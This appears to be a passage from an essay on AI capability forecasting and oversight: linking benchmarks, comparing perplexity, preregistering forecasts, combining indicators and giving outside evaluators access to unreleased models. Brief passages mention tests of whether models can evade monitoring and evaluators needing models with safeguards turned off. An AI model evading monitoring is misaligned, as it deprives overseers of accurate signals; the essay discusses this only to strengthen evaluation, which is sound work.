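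Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less about loss as a measure than the headlines suggested. Pachocki lists progress outside pretraining among its weaknesses, and Kaplan would keep it as an early warning. If loss gives only a lower bound on ability, a low loss can help rule an ability in, but a high loss can't rule it out. A binding limit needs an indicator that can rule abilities out, so it seems best to treat a fall in loss as a reason to test more and to base the limit on tests of the finished model.

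### Replacing a test without breaking the series

A capability index, unlike loss, needs a steady supply of harder tests, and there can be little time to replace an old one. For example, the best score on MMLU rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% by 2023, and Understanding AI reports that it then rose by less than four points in two years.

Models that take both tests let us put the scores on a common scale, as in the earlier example of the easy and hard tests, provided that their scores are not close to either test's floor or ceiling. Suppose model A scores 60% on the old test and 10% on the new one, and model B scores 80% and 23%. For both models, the difference in log-odds shows that the new test is 2.6 units harder. If a later model C scores 50% on the new test, its ability is 2.6 units above the old test's difficulty, which corresponds to a score of 93% on the old test.

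With 200 items in each test, the link has a standard error of about 0.18 units, or two months of progress at one unit a year. Running eight models on both tests instead of two would roughly halve that error, but adding newer models that take only the new test would not reduce it. If the estimated gap varied widely between models, the tests would probably be measuring different skills, and the forecaster should start a new series.

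Perplexity also needs linking, because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 4,000-byte text, for a total loss of 800 nats. If one splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes and by ln 2 gives 0.29 bits per byte for both.

Bits-per-byte scores aren't comparable if the test texts differ. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, so that both the text and the tokens were the same, and reported 0.819. But each additional developer that receives the set increases the risk that it will leak into training data. A neutral organisation could hold the text and run the models itself.

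### Fixing the analysis before the data arrive

A forecaster's choices after seeing the scores can determine the forecast. dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's progress using different but defensible subsets of the models, such as only public models or only Opus models. If a rule depends on the trend's slope, everyone affected by it will prefer the subset that suits them.

Forecasters can remedy this by publishing their analysis plan before the next models come out. The plan should name the test version, the scaffold and budget, the models to include and how to date them, the curve to fit, and the probability that triggers the response. For OpenAI's loss series, a forecaster could record now that the faster pace implies a loss of 0.683 for a frontier model released in May 2027, while the older pace implies 0.750. One result near either number would be more persuasive than any bend in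 the existing data.

Plans sometimes need correcting, for example when a scaffold turns out to be broken. The forecaster should then publish the results of both the original and revised plans, so that readers can see how much the change affected the outcome.

### Using several indicators

If a developer holds down one measure, a gap will usually open between it and the others. Kaplan proposes combining a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants people to track how much of the development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving.

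Anthropic had already published some figures of this kind. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August and took some part in over 90% of it. In one week of July, 6% of the computing power for that work went to safety. The first figure depends heavily on what counts as leading, and only Anthropic can currently judge that.

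A rule with several indicators also has to specify how many must cross before anyone acts. The table assumes three independent indicators, each with an 80% chance of detecting a real crossing in time and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Act when | Real crossing detected | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one crosses | 99% | 14% |
| Two of three cross | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three cross | 51% | 0.01% |

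Real indicators overlap, so combining them helps less than it would if they were independent. Requiring two of three to cross their thresholds looks like a good compromise, but the rules also differ in how easily a developer can avoid triggering them. A developer needs to keep only one indicator below its threshold if the rule requires all three to cross, but must keep all three below if any one is enough. For inexpensive responses such as extra testing, the "any one" rule is probably worth its false alarms.

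### Giving outsiders access to unreleased models

None of this upkeep helps if only the developer knows which models exist. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the AECI, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, someone who tracked only public models was about three months behind, a delay that would use up the entire lead time of a three-month warning.

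Outsiders can't verify delays either. Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the actual one, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day rule.

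Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has argued that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture. He cited METR's investigation, but readers could not check much of it because of Anthropic's redactions.

The kind of access evaluators get matters as much as the promise of access. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post from 2024, inferred that the UK's AISI had been able to test that model only with its refusals in place, while Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. A tester who can't get past a model's refusals may report that the model lacks an ability that users later elicit. Evaluators need the model without its safeguards, enough computing time to elicit its best performance, and a dated list of every model in training. They also need permission to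 publish results showing that the developer has crossed its own limit.
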